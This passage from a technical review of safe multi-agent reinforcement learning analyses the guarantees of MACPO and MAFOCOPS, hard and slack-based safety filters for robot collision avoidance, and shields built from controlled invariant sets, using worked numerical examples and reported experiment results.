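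Kuba and colleagues used this result to build an algorithm called HATRPO. MACPO uses the same sequential updates, drawing a new random order of agents at each iteration. Each agent also has its own policy network. Kuba and colleagues show why this can matter with a game in which half of the n agents must choose one action and the other half must choose another. Agents that share a policy can earn at most 2/2ⁿ of the best return, which is half with two agents and less than 1 per cent with eight.

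### The cost bound and the theorem

MACPO needs a similar bound for costs. Lemma 4.3 in Gu and colleagues' paper gives one for each cost of each agent:

> *J*_C(new) ≤ *J*_C(old) + *L*_C + ν_C × *D*

*L*_C is the surrogate for the change in cost and depends only on that agent's new policy. *D* is the sum, over all agents, of each agent's largest KL divergence in any state. The coefficient ν_C is 4γ max|*A*_C| / (1 − γ)², where *A*_C is the cost advantage.

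Each agent in turn maximises its reward surrogate minus a KL penalty, over a restricted set of policies. A policy qualifies only if it keeps the right-hand side of the lemma within the agent's own limit, after accounting for earlier agents' changes. It must also lie within a radius that keeps the other agents' costs within their limits. This radius is the smallest value obtained by dividing the margin left under each of those limits by the corresponding cost's ν_C.

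Gu and colleagues state in Theorem 4.4 that when joint policies are updated this way, at every iteration the expected return never falls and every expected cost stays within its limit. They conclude that agents following the procedure explore only safe policies.

### Testing the guarantee

The proof requires a starting policy that already meets every limit. If one agent exceeds its limit, any agent that updates before it has a negative KL radius. KL divergence is never negative, so no policy, including the current one, satisfies that agent's constraint. A comment in the pseudocode nevertheless allows unsafe starting policies and refers readers to the experiments, which used a more approximate algorithm.

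The procedure also needs the exact advantage of every joint action in every state. Six agents with ten actions each have a million joint actions per state, and the simulated robots in the experiments have continuous actions, which no algorithm can list.

Even with exact values, the permitted policy updates are tiny. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν_C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600. The squared term reflects how errors compound. At this discount factor, an episode has an effective length of about 100 steps, so a new policy can divert the agents at any of about 100 steps, and each diversion can affect about 100 more. If an agent's cost is 1 below its limit and its surrogate predicts no increase, the KL divergences of the whole team can add up to at most 1/39,600, or about 0.000025. An agent that used this entire allowance could raise its probability of choosing an action from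 50 per cent to 50.36 per cent. If six agents shared the allowance equally, each could reach about 50.15 per cent.

The allowance shrinks as any agent approaches its limit. An agent that has used its whole budget stops the others from updating unless it first lowers its own cost, even if their updates would not affect that cost. The theorem still holds, because the return has not fallen. But the best feasible policy often uses the whole budget, so learning slows as the agents approach that policy. Achiam and colleagues had the same problem with one agent and wrote that the guaranteed update would take steps too small to be practical.

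The lemma also has a gap that smaller policy updates cannot close. Suppose that whenever a second car crosses on red, the first car ends up in dangerous traffic at the next step and incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does. The first car's actions don't affect its cost, so its cost advantages are all zero, and so are *L*_C and ν_C. According to the lemma, its expected cost cannot rise. But if the second car starts crossing on red 60 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent, the first car's expected cost rises from about 0.2 to about 0.6.

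The proof goes wrong when it applies the single-agent bound to the team. That bound requires the cost advantage of the joint action, because all the agents' actions together determine the next state. The proof instead uses an advantage that depends only on one agent's action and averages over the others' actions under their old policies, so it omits the effect of their new policies on the next state. For small updates, the omitted effect shrinks in proportion to the change in the other agents' action probabilities. The KL term shrinks with the square of that change, so it becomes too small to cover the omitted effect.

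The cost guarantee in Theorem 4.4 is therefore assured only when agents do not affect one another's later costs. This condition excludes the red-light example that Gu and colleagues use to motivate their model. A sound bound must account for every agent's effect on each cost, including when the whole team shares one cost. According to *SafeDiSTL*, *IsCPO* passes information about earlier agents' updates to later agents, which is a step towards such a bound.

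### The algorithm that Gu and colleagues ran

The practical version of MACPO takes much larger steps. It drops the KL terms from the objective and the cost constraint, and limits each agent's KL divergence, averaged over sampled states, to a fixed value δ. It also replaces the reward and cost surrogates with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. If *x* is the change in the agent's network parameters and *d* is its cost limit, the problem becomes:

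> maximise *g*·*x* subject to: *J*_C + *b*·*x* ≤ *d* and ½*x*ᵀ*Hx* ≤ δ

Here *g* and *b* are the directions in which the reward and cost surrogates rise fastest, and the matrix *H* describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. In most of the experiments, δ was 0.0065 per agent, about 257 times the limit for the whole team from the earlier calculation.

A policy with only two parameters shows what the update does. Suppose the trust region is a circle of radius 1, the limit is 25, *g* is (1, 0) and *b* is (4, 3). The solution depends on the current cost:

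| Current cost | Update | Estimated change in return | Estimated cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (1, 0) | +1 | 19 |
| 22 | (0.96, −0.28) | +0.96 | 25 |
| 28 | (0, −1) | 0 | 25 |
| 31 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 | 26 |

At a cost of 15, the limit doesn't affect the update. At 22, the best step for reward would raise the estimated cost to 26, so the update turns slightly away from that step and gives up little reward. At 28, getting back within the limit uses up the whole step. At 31, no update in the circle is feasible, because the largest possible reduction is 5. MACPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and moves in the direction that lowers cost most for a step of that size.

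Solving the problem also produces multipliers, but MACPO recomputes them at each update, whereas a persistent Lagrange multiplier accumulates across updates. With MACPO, no penalty from an old violation therefore remains once the cost is back under the limit.

Because the linear estimates can be wrong, MACPO follows each solution with a line search. It tries the full step and then shorter ones until the surrogate return improves and the estimated cost meets the limit. If no step passes, it takes the recovery step. The line search reuses episodes from the old policy, so the new policy's true cost can be measured only by running it.

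Gu and colleagues expect recovery to be easy because the updates are small. But they give a recovery rule only for agents with a single cost, and one recovery step may not be enough, as the last row of the table shows. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that MACPO's updates often become infeasible, and that the recovery steps sometimes undo earlier progress and waste samples.

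The gap in the lemma also affects the cost constraints. Each agent checks its limit using the cost measured at the start of the iteration plus the estimated effect of its own update. Suppose six agents control parts of one robot and all receive a cost when it gets too close to a wall. If that cost is 1 below the limit, each agent may make a change that raises it by 1. Every check passes, but together the changes raise the cost by about 6, to about 5 over the limit.

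The practical algorithm keeps the theorem's sequential updates and its check on estimated cost, but neither half of the guarantee. A recovery step can lower the return, and a policy that passes the check can still exceed the limit. For one agent, Achiam and colleagues do prove a weaker result for the trust-region update before the straight-line approximation. The new policy's expected cost can exceed the limit by at most:

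> √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With δ = 0.0065, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the possible excess is about 113. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing at these settings.

Gu and colleagues call MACPO's constraints "hard" and MAPPO-Lagrangian's "soft". "Hard" fits MACPO's update, which rejects any step that fails its cost check, however high the estimated reward. But the check is on expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit.

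### The 2021 experiments

Gu and colleagues built two sets of simulated tasks, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, in which several agents each control some of the joints of one or two robots. In the MuJoCo comparisons, between two and six agents shared a robot. Every unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the limits were low compared with the length of an episode, which was 1,000 steps in MuJoCo and 2,000 in Robosuite:

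| Task | A step is unsafe when | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | the robot is within 1.8 m of a wall or topples over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant | the robot is within 1.8 m of a wall or topples over | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | the robot is within 9 m of a moving bomb | 5 |
| Two-arm peg-in-hole | the peg comes too close to a marked area | 30 |

They trained MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with five random seeds each, and compared them with three algorithms that ignore costs: IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO. They report that both constrained algorithms brought costs to zero in the main MuJoCo tasks and almost to zero in the peg-in-hole task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned higher returns than MACPO, and beat MAPPO on the Ant tasks. Neither constrained algorithm beat HAPPO's return on any task. HAPPO is the most informative baseline because its agents also update in sequence, but without a constraint.

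These results support the practical algorithm, not the theorem. The agents started from unsafe policies, so they violated the limits early in training, which the theorem rules out. The paper presents returns and costs only as curves, so the loss of return is hard to quantify. All the baselines ignored cost, so beating them on safety does not show how MACPO compares with a well-tuned fixed penalty. In tests from 2026, MACPO's returns were low.

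The limits are also less strict than they look if they apply to discounted costs, as the paper's definition implies. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is unsafe at every one of the last 500 steps of a 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of about 0.65, which is within the limit for ManyAgent Ant.

### MAFOCOPS: the same problem without the matrix

Computing MACPO's update involves the inverse of *H*, which is expensive for large networks. MAFOCOPS, the algorithm that Zhao, Yang and colleagues propose, avoids this by first working out the ideal new policy as a table of probabilities, ignoring whether any network can represent it. In each state, the probability of an action is:

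> new probability ∝ old probability × exp((*A*_R − ν*A*_C) / λ)

*A*_R is the reward advantage given the agents already updated, ν is the weight on cost, and λ, which is not the multiplier of the previous section, controls how far the policy moves. Suppose two actions each start with a probability of 50 per cent. The first has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and the second has a reward advantage of −1 and a cost advantage of −2. With λ at 2.2, the value used in most of the experiments, the first action's probability rises to 71 per cent if ν is 0, stays at 50 per cent if ν is 0.5, and falls to 29 per cent if ν is 1.

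MAFOCOPS then trains the agent's network towards these probabilities by ordinary gradient descent. It ignores sampled states in which the policy has already moved too far and stops early if the average KL divergence exceeds the trust region.

In theory, both λ and ν come from solving the constrained problem exactly, but Zhao, Yang and colleagues fix λ in advance and adjust ν with the ordinary Lagrange multiplier update, capping it at 1.3 in the MuJoCo tests. The learning rate there was 0.00005, so a cost 100 above the limit raised ν by only 0.005 per update, and going from zero to the cap would take 260 such updates. They class MAFOCOPS with MACPO as a "hard" method, but as implemented it penalizes cost, and its network update does not separately check that the estimated cost is within the limit.

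The worst-case bound applies to the ideal policy when the update starts from a feasible one. The amount by which the new policy could violate the constraint grows with the sum of the agents' KL divergences. The proof of this bound relies on the same step as Lemma 4.3, so it has the same gap.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested MAFOCOPS on the MuJoCo tasks with much looser limits than in 2021: 50 for the main Ant tasks, 30 for HalfCheetah and 25 for the main ManyAgent Ant tasks. They set these limits at half the cost that standard algorithms incurred after a million samples, and trained for 10 million samples. They report that MAFOCOPS, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian all met the limits, and that MAFOCOPS performed best overall. In four of the tasks, it achieved on average 84.5 per cent of HAPPO's return with about 10 per cent of its cost. The loss of return ranged from 4 per cent in a two-agent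 Ant task to 33 per cent in a two-agent HalfCheetah task. They chose λ and the cap on ν from trials on the same four tasks, so the results may overstate its performance.

MAFOCOPS's gain in speed is clearer. It processed 270 steps per second to MACPO's 218 with two agents controlling the Ant, and 115 to MACPO's 73 with eight. MACPO's returns also fell when six agents controlled the ManyAgent Ant, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues suggest that the growing complexity of its computation caused this. Removing the cap on ν lowered MAFOCOPS's average return from 84.5 to 79.2 per cent of HAPPO's and raised its average cost from 9.9 to 12.6 per cent, so allowing a heavier penalty on cost did not make the agents safer.

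## Correcting unsafe actions: hard projection and projection with slack

Multipliers and constrained policy updates both work on a policy's average cost, so neither can stop a particular action that is about to cause a collision. A safety filter can, because it checks each action before the agents carry it out. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) built two versions of such a filter for several agents, one with hard constraints and one that allows slack but penalizes it. Both versions enforce the same limits in the same tasks, so the experiment is an unusually direct comparison of hard and soft enforcement.

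In their model, each agent pursues its own reward under state-wise constraints. Each constraint requires a value *c*_j(*x*) to stay at or below a limit *C*_j. A constraint can involve more than one agent, such as a minimum distance between two robots.

### Predicting the effect of an action

To correct an action in time, the filter has to predict how the action will change each constraint value. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues do not assume that anyone has a model of the environment. They extend a single-agent method that Gal Dalal and colleagues published in 2018, which learns the effect of actions from experience and approximates it with a straight line:

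> *c*_j at the next step ≈ *c*_j(*x*) + *g*_j(*x*)·*a*

Here *a* lists the action components of all the agents, so it contains six numbers for three agents that accelerate in a plane. The sensitivity *g*_j(*x*) also contains six numbers, each of which estimates how much *c*_j changes per unit of one action component. A small neural network computes the sensitivity from the current state, so the sensitivity can differ from state to state. In any one state, however, doubling an action doubles its predicted effect.

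The training data come from agents that act at random for many episodes. Each record contains a state, the joint action and the next state, and a separate network for each constraint learns to minimise the squared error between the predicted and measured values. In *deep-rl*, the published code for the method, Nisioti, Gkouletsos and colleagues collect the data in the simulator, then train the constraint networks, and then train the agents. Because no filter exists during the random phase, running it on physical robots would cause the collisions that the filter is meant to prevent, unless engineers already had suitable data. The collision counts that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues report for training appear to start after the random phase.

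### The hard program

Each agent's policy proposes an action, and a central filter joins the proposals into one joint action, π(*x*). The filter then solves this problem:

> minimise ‖*a* − π(*x*)‖² subject to: *c*_j(*x*) + *g*_j(*x*)·*a* ≤ *C*_j for every *j*

The solution is the joint action closest to the proposal among those the filter predicts to be safe. If the proposal itself is predicted to be safe, it goes through unchanged. This operation is a projection. The problem is a quadratic program because it minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints, and it has exactly one solution as long as at least one action meets all the constraints.

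Dalal and colleagues assumed that only one constraint at a time would need correcting, which reduces the problem to a short formula. This assumption fails easily with several agents, since a robot between two others may have to avoid both at once. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore use a numerical solver.

"Closest" refers to the distance between actions, not to return. The filter divides a correction among the agents according to how strongly each one's action affects the constraint, without considering how the change affects their return. It can therefore correct a robot that is about to reach its target as much as one that has just set out. The filter also needs every agent's state and proposed action at every step, so even after training the agents cannot act on their own observations alone. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues hope eventually to remove the filter after training by including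 its interventions in the reward, so that the policies learn to be safe.

Suppose two robots on a line must keep a gap of at least 1, and each can move at most 0.3 per step. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their movements away from each other, the next gap is the current gap plus *u*₁ + *u*₂. If the current gap is 0.5 and both robots propose to approach by 0.3, they would collide. To restore the gap to 1, their movements must add up to 0.5, and the closest safe joint action is for each to move away by 0.25.

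From a gap of 0.3, the robots' movements would have to add up to 0.7, but they can total at most 0.6, so the hard program has no solution. If the filter then lets the proposal through, the robots drive into each other, although they could have moved apart.

Robots with a working filter can still end up this close. They may start that way, a gust of wind may push them together, or an action that meets the limit at one step may leave them moving too fast to meet it at the next.

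The limit on movement strongly affects the outcome of this example. The program that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues print has no limits on the actions, although their text stresses that the agents have limited control. Without such limits, the program's solution would move each robot away by 0.35. Each robot would actually move only 0.3, leaving a gap of 0.9, which is much better than a collision. Agents that can move any distance can nearly always meet a minimum separation by moving further apart. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues report that their hard program was often infeasible, which suggests that their code did include action limits.

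However, leaving the limits out of the program and cutting the actions down afterwards does not work well in general. Suppose the gap is 0.3, and one of the two robots can move at most 0.6 and the other at most 0.3. A program without the limits still assigns each robot 0.35, the slower robot's action is cut to 0.3, and the gap ends at 0.95. A program with the limits assigns 0.3 to the slower robot and 0.4 to the faster one, and the gap reaches 1.

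### Slack and its price

The soft version adds a slack variable ε_j for each constraint and charges a price ρ for every unit of slack:

> minimise ‖*a* − π(*x*)‖² + ρ × (sum of all ε_j) subject to: *c*_j(*x*) + *g*_j(*x*)·*a* ≤ *C*_j + ε_j and ε_j ≥ 0 for every *j*

This program always has a solution, because the slack can be as large as necessary. If the gap is 0.3 and the penalty on slack is high, each robot moves 0.3 away from the other. This widens the gap to 0.9, which is 0.1 short of the limit. At the next step, each robot has to move only another 0.05 to restore the full gap.

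If the penalty weight ρ is large enough, a filter with slack breaks a limit only when no action can satisfy all the limits. Specifically, if ρ is greater than the largest Lagrange multiplier at the hard program's solution, both versions choose the same action whenever the hard program is feasible. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues rely on this result about exact penalties, for which they cite Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*.

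These multipliers apply to the correction of a single joint action, unlike the multiplier that Lagrangian methods adjust throughout training. Each one is the rate at which the squared distance from the proposal falls as the limit is loosened. From a gap of 0.5, the correction changes each robot's movement by 0.55, so the squared distance is 2 × 0.55² = 0.605. If the filter accepted a gap of 0.99 instead of 1, each change would be 0.545 and the squared distance about 0.594. Loosening the limit by 0.01 therefore reduces the squared distance by about 0.011, and the multiplier is 1.1. The same loosening adds a slack penalty of 0.01 × ρ, so it is worthwhile only if ρ is below 1.1.

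At ρ = 0.6, loosening remains worthwhile until the robots merely stop:

| Gap now | Hard program | Slack, ρ = 0.6 | Slack, ρ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | each approaches by 0.1; gap 1 | each approaches by 0.1; gap 1 | each approaches by 0.1; gap 1 |
| 0.5 | each retreats by 0.25; gap 1 | both stop; gap 0.5 | each retreats by 0.25; gap 1 |
| 0.3 | no solution; both approach and collide | both stop; gap 0.3 | each retreats by 0.3; gap 0.9 |

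A low penalty weight on the slack is enough for small corrections but not for large ones, because the multiplier grows with the size of the correction. A filter with a low weight is therefore weakest in the most dangerous situations. The full retreat from a gap of 0.3, for example, requires a weight of at least 1.2. Although its weight is too low for the full retreat, the filter with slack still avoids the collision that hard projection allows.

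Neither version gets the robots past each other. Once the gap is back to 1, both robots still propose to move closer and the filter cancels both movements, so they stand still without breaking any limit. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock and infeasibility among the open problems of hard filters that use barrier functions.

The exact-penalty result also applies only to the predicted constraint values. Suppose the network predicts that a movement of 0.1 changes the gap by 0.1, but the wheels slip and the true change is 0.08. If the gap starts at 0.5, the filter moves each robot away by 0.25 to reach a predicted gap of 1. The real gap is 0.9, although the program used no slack.

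### Choosing the price

The multipliers are unknown until the hard program is solved, and they change with the state, the proposal and the units. They are largest when actions have little immediate effect on a constraint. Suppose a robot's acceleration ranges from −1 to 1, and one unit of acceleration changes a constraint value by 0.001 within a step. If the robot proposes an acceleration of 1 and has to switch to −1, the multiplier is 2 × 2 / 0.001 = 4,000.

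Sheebaelhamd and colleagues chose ρ = 1,000 by inspection because computing the multipliers takes time. With this value, the filter would reduce this robot's acceleration only from 1 to 0.5 and would loosen a limit it could have met. Whether this happened in their tasks depends on the learnt sensitivities, which they do not report.

A designer can't just choose a very large penalty weight either. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a large penalty of this kind may be detrimental. Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026), whose robot-control solver *ElastiQP* builds slack into every inequality constraint, explain that very large weights make the calculation numerically unreliable. The multipliers in their robot tasks were often no greater than 1, and they suggest a weight of 1,000 as a reasonable default for control. *Deep FlexQP*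 (2025) instead learns a rule that adjusts the weights as the solver runs. The rule is trained to keep each weight at least as large as the corresponding multiplier.

The guarantee also requires the penalty to be proportional to the slack. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the slack instead, a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the objective, so the filter always leaves some violation when it corrects an unsafe action. With a squared penalty and ρ = 10, the two robots at a gap of 0.5 move apart only to about 0.95, although they could reach the limit. Raising ρ reduces the shortfall but never removes it.

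The two kinds of penalty also resolve conflicts differently. Suppose a robot between two fixed obstacles must stay at least 1 away from both. It is 0.8 from the left one and 1.0 from the right one, and it proposes to stay where it is. With a proportional penalty, moving right by 0.1 would leave the total shortfall at 0.2, so the robot does not move. With a large squared penalty, it moves to the middle and misses both limits by 0.1.

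Morton and colleagues prefer the proportional penalty because it confines violations to the constraints that actually conflict. They tested this on a simulated humanoid with one constraint that could not be met alongside the others. ElastiQP violated one constraint, while two solvers with squared penalties violated 28 and 29. The proportional penalty makes sense when a task demands more torque than a motor can supply, since only the task should be relaxed. For distances between robots, the squared penalty may be the safer choice. If collision risk rises steeply as a gap closes, two gaps of 0.9 are better than one of 0.8 and one of 1.0.

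A separate penalty for each constraint lets the designer decide which one is violated when they can't all be satisfied. Morton and colleagues describe a robot backed into a corner while an obstacle moves towards it. The robot collides with the obstacle if crossing the workspace boundary carries the higher penalty, and crosses the boundary if the collision does. The designer of a robot team could similarly set a higher penalty for contact with a person than for contact between robots. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues used the same penalty for every constraint, which suited their task because all their constraints concerned the same kind of collision.

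### The 2021 experiment

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tested three simulated agents that each had to reach a target without hitting the others. The farther an agent was from its target, the lower its reward. The agents learnt with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm in which each agent has its own joint critic and a policy network that outputs one definite action. Agents explore by adding random noise to that action.

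The paper compares three versions of MADDPG: one with no filter, one with the hard filter and one with the soft filter. It calls the version with no filter unconstrained, but the reward penalises collisions, so that version is closer to a fixed-penalty method. The experiment therefore tests what a filter adds to such a method.

Each training run lasted 8,000 episodes, and the tests after training lasted 100. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues repeated everything with 10 random seeds. In normal conditions, neither filtered version violated a constraint in training or testing. They then made the task harder in two ways. In one setting, agents could start in unsafe positions. In the other, a random disturbance hit the agents after every step, which the filter could not predict. The averages per run were:

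| Setting | Measure | No filter | Hard filter | Soft filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | Collisions in training | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Unsafe starts | Collisions in testing | 1,387 | 137 | 53 |
| Unsafe starts | Total reward in training | −94.5 | −84.1 | −136.4 |
| Disturbances | Collisions in training | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
| Disturbances | Collisions in testing | 1,500 | 678 | 41 |
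| Disturbances | Total reward in training | −92.0 | −89.7 | −86.5 |

(Most of the printed averages end in fractions such as .44 or .11. That fits nine runs better than ten, since an average of ten whole numbers has only one decimal place.)

The soft filter reduced training collisions by about 98 per cent both with unsafe starts and with disturbances. The hard filter reduced them by 84 per cent with unsafe starts but only 42 per cent with disturbances. This difference is consistent with how often the hard program was infeasible, which happened in 20.9 per cent of episodes with unsafe starts and 56.7 per cent with disturbances.

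Collisions per episode show how much the agents improved after training. With unsafe starts and no filter, collisions fell from about 22 per episode in training to 14 in testing. With the hard filter they fell from 3.4 to 1.4, and with the soft filter they stayed at about 0.5. Many of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, because some agents started too close together for any action to separate them in time.

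### What the comparison measures

When the penalty on slack is high enough, the hard and soft filters choose the same action in every state where the hard program is feasible. The difference in collisions therefore starts in the infeasible states, where the soft filter applied the best available correction and the hard filter, which had no fallback, left the agents' proposed actions uncorrected.

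A hard filter with a sensible fallback might have done much better. In the two-robot example, a rule that moves both robots apart at full speed whenever the program fails produces the same action as the soft filter. Engineers can also prepare a backup policy for such states. The experiment provides good evidence that a filter must return some safe-looking action when its constraints conflict, but it does not show that soft limits are safer than hard ones.

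Another problem is that the published algorithm adds exploration noise after the correction. A corrected action often puts the agents exactly on the limit, so even a little noise can take them over it. If the filter restores a gap of 1 and the noise then moves each robot 0.02 towards the other, the gap falls to 0.96. Adding the noise first would let the filter correct it along with the rest of the action. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues suggest tightening the limits by a tolerance, which would also help. With a required gap of 1.1, the same noise would leave 1.06. The noise seems to have done little harm in normal conditions, where there were no violations, but it may have contributed to the collisions in the other two settings.

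Sheebaelhamd and colleagues write that the filters did not reduce the agents' ability to reach their targets. The results with disturbances support this, since the three 95 per cent confidence intervals for reward overlap, but the results with unsafe starts do not. With unsafe starts, the soft filter's interval (−146.8 to −126.0) lies entirely below the intervals for the hard filter (−95.0 to −73.2) and no filter (−108.1 to −80.8). The paper omits the reward curves for unsafe starts on the grounds that they show a similar result.

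The soft filter may reduce task performance relative to the hard filter by more than the 52-point difference in their scores. Collisions lower the reward, and the soft filter had about 23,000 fewer of them per run. If the reported totals include the collision penalty, agents with the soft filter scored lower despite receiving fewer penalties, so they must have spent more time far from their targets. This may be because the soft filter makes agents that start too close together move apart first, while the hard filter often lets them head straight for their targets.

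The agents also learn little from being corrected. The critics train on the actions the agents carried out, but each policy update uses the critic's value for the policy's uncorrected proposal. The critic's estimate of future return also assumes uncorrected proposals. In dangerous states the filter rarely lets an unsafe proposal through, so the critic has few examples of what one would lead to. The policy can therefore keep proposing unsafe actions and rely on the filter to change them.

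All of these results come from one simple task with three agents, and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to more complex environments.

### Later filters and comparisons

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with several learning agents in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test, by Morton and colleagues, involved no learning. They recorded control problems for a robot arm, a pair of arms and a humanoid with 28 joints, then tightened one constraint until no command could satisfy every constraint. Four solvers with hard constraints returned no usable command for any of these infeasible problems. One of them could take more than 90 milliseconds to report that the humanoid's problem was infeasible, when the controller needed an answer within 1 millisecond. ElastiQP returned a command for the humanoid in 0.05 milliseconds on average when it could start from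 the previous solution.

This protection added little computation time when the constraints were compatible. On the humanoid's feasible problems, ElastiQP took 45 microseconds, compared with 43 for the fastest hard solver. Adding a variable for every constraint, as Sheebaelhamd and colleagues did, raised that solver's time to about 2,000 microseconds. ElastiQP avoids the extra variables by capping each constraint's multiplier at its penalty weight, ρ. In the two-robot example, the multiplier is 1.1 at a gap of 0.5, but at a gap of 0.3 it would grow without limit if the cap did not stop it at ρ. The time saved could matter for large teams, because the number of pairs that must avoid each other grows much faster than the number of agents, from 3 pairs for three agents to 1,225 for 50.

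Other recent methods keep the hard program and assume that it has a solution. *CALOS* (2026), a filter for single quadrotor drones, projects three proposed torques onto five linear constraints. Its solution is unique whenever the constraints are compatible, which is the same condition as in the 2021 program. CALOS can also run a faster, approximate correction when thousands of simulated drones train in parallel. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* proves that each agent stays safe if it starts close enough to a set of safe states and the equations for its correction can be solved. Users of these methods have to show that the assumption holds for their robots.

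Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, point out that a group of three or more agents can enter a state in which every pair could avoid a collision on its own, but no joint action avoids all the collisions. Identifying these states for every possible group takes too much computation. Their system instead trains the agents to stay out of situations where conflicts are likely, and when several neighbours come close, its filter deals with the most urgent pair first. They report far fewer conflicts and little loss of efficiency compared with systems that lack these layers.

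Putting one pair first has a similar effect to giving its constraint the largest slack penalty. But a program with slack still includes the other constraints, so it will choose an action that also helps a third robot if that does not worsen the most urgent gap. A filter that covers only one pair does not favor that action.

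## Keeping safety attainable over time: safe regions, shields and barrier functions

A filter that checks one step ahead can approve every action and still let the agents reach a state where no action can prevent a violation. Suppose two robots approach each other head-on in a narrow corridor, each at 2 m/s, and must stay at least 0.5 m apart. Each can brake at 1 m/s², so each travels 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m before it stops. They must therefore start braking when they are at least 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5 m apart. At 3 m apart they still meet the limit with 2.5 m to spare, but even if both brake fully at that moment, the gap falls below 0.5 m after about 0.8 seconds and they collide after one second.

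A one-step filter intervenes much later. If it acts every 0.1 seconds, the robots close by 0.4 m per step, and from a gap of 3 m it allows six more steps at full speed. When the gap is 0.6 m, the filter predicts that it will shrink to 0.2 m in the next step. Full braking would raise that only to 0.21 m, so the hard program from the previous section has no solution. With slack, the filter makes both robots brake, but they still collide at about 1.8 m/s each.

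### Safe regions

The one-step filter lacks recursive feasibility, the property that a safe action now always leaves a safe action available at the next step. A designer can obtain this property by keeping the agents inside a controlled invariant set. Every state in such a set meets the limits, and from every state some joint action leads to another state in the set. For the two robots, with gap *d* and speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂, one such set is:

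> *d* ≥ 0.5 + *v*₁²/2 + *v*₂²/2

The two fractions are the braking distances. When both robots brake fully, the gap shrinks by as much as the braking distances do, so the inequality still holds. A filter that permits only actions leading to states in this set can therefore always permit at least braking.

The largest controlled invariant set contains every state from which the agents can stay safe forever. Once they leave it, they will eventually violate a constraint, whatever they do. A smaller invariant set is just as safe, but it rules out states where the agents could have earned reward. If the robots could swerve or reverse, for example, the largest set would include some gaps that the inequality excludes.

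The inequality also assumes that both robots brake. A robot that can't count on the other needs a larger margin:

| What the other robot does | What this robot does | Gap needed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once | Brakes to a halt | 4.5 m |
| Brakes one second late | Brakes to a halt | 6.5 m |
| Never brakes | Brakes, then reverses at 2 m/s | 8.5 m |

In the last case, the robot also needs unlimited room behind it. If it can't reverse, no gap is large enough, because the other robot eventually reaches it.

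*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) treats this worst case as a game against an adversary that tries to cause a violation. Its robust invariant set contains the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the adversary does. The agent pursues reward only inside this set and takes the safest available action elsewhere. When two robots are 6 m apart, one that assumes the worst would already have abandoned its task, even though cooperating robots could continue at full speed for a moment.

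### Shields

A shield blocks actions that would take the system out of a safe region, which engineers compute before training. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues developed shields for several learning agents in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021). Engineers first build a simplified model of the environment that lists a finite set of states and the transition each joint action causes. They then write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "two agents never occupy the same cell".

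A program combines the model and the rule into a game in which the environment determines what the agents observe and the shield picks the joint action. It then computes the winning region, the states from which the shield can keep the rule satisfied forever. This region is an invariant set for the simplified model.

During training, the shield allows any joint action that stays in the winning region. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalizes the agents it corrected. If two robots stand in adjacent cells and one proposes to move into the other, only that robot has to stay put. The filters in the previous section would instead spread the correction over both robots.

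The model can leave out most of the environment. In one of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' examples, it tracks only the distance between two agents, which learn everything else from experience. The guarantee covers training as well as later use, but only if the model includes everything the real agents can do. For example, a model in which robots stop instantly would allow the approach at 3 m.

A central shield also has to cover every combination of the agents' positions and actions. On a grid with 100 cells and five actions per agent, two agents have 10,000 joint positions and 25 joint actions, while four agents have 100 million joint positions and 625 joint actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute central shields for more than two agents in their grid mazes.

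They therefore also built factored shields, each of which covers one block of cells and whichever agents are in it. An agent can cross a border only if one shield allows it to leave and another allows it to join. If the second shield blocks the move, the agent stays where it is, so the first shield must have kept its cell free. The scheme requires "stay" to be always available as a safe action, which holds for agents on a grid but not for a robot moving at 2 m/s, because the robot cannot stop instantly.

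In four mazes with two agents, both kinds of shield eliminated collisions. The rewards below are averages over evaluation episodes after 1,000 training episodes, in 10 runs:

| Maze | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
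| MIT | 0.90 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

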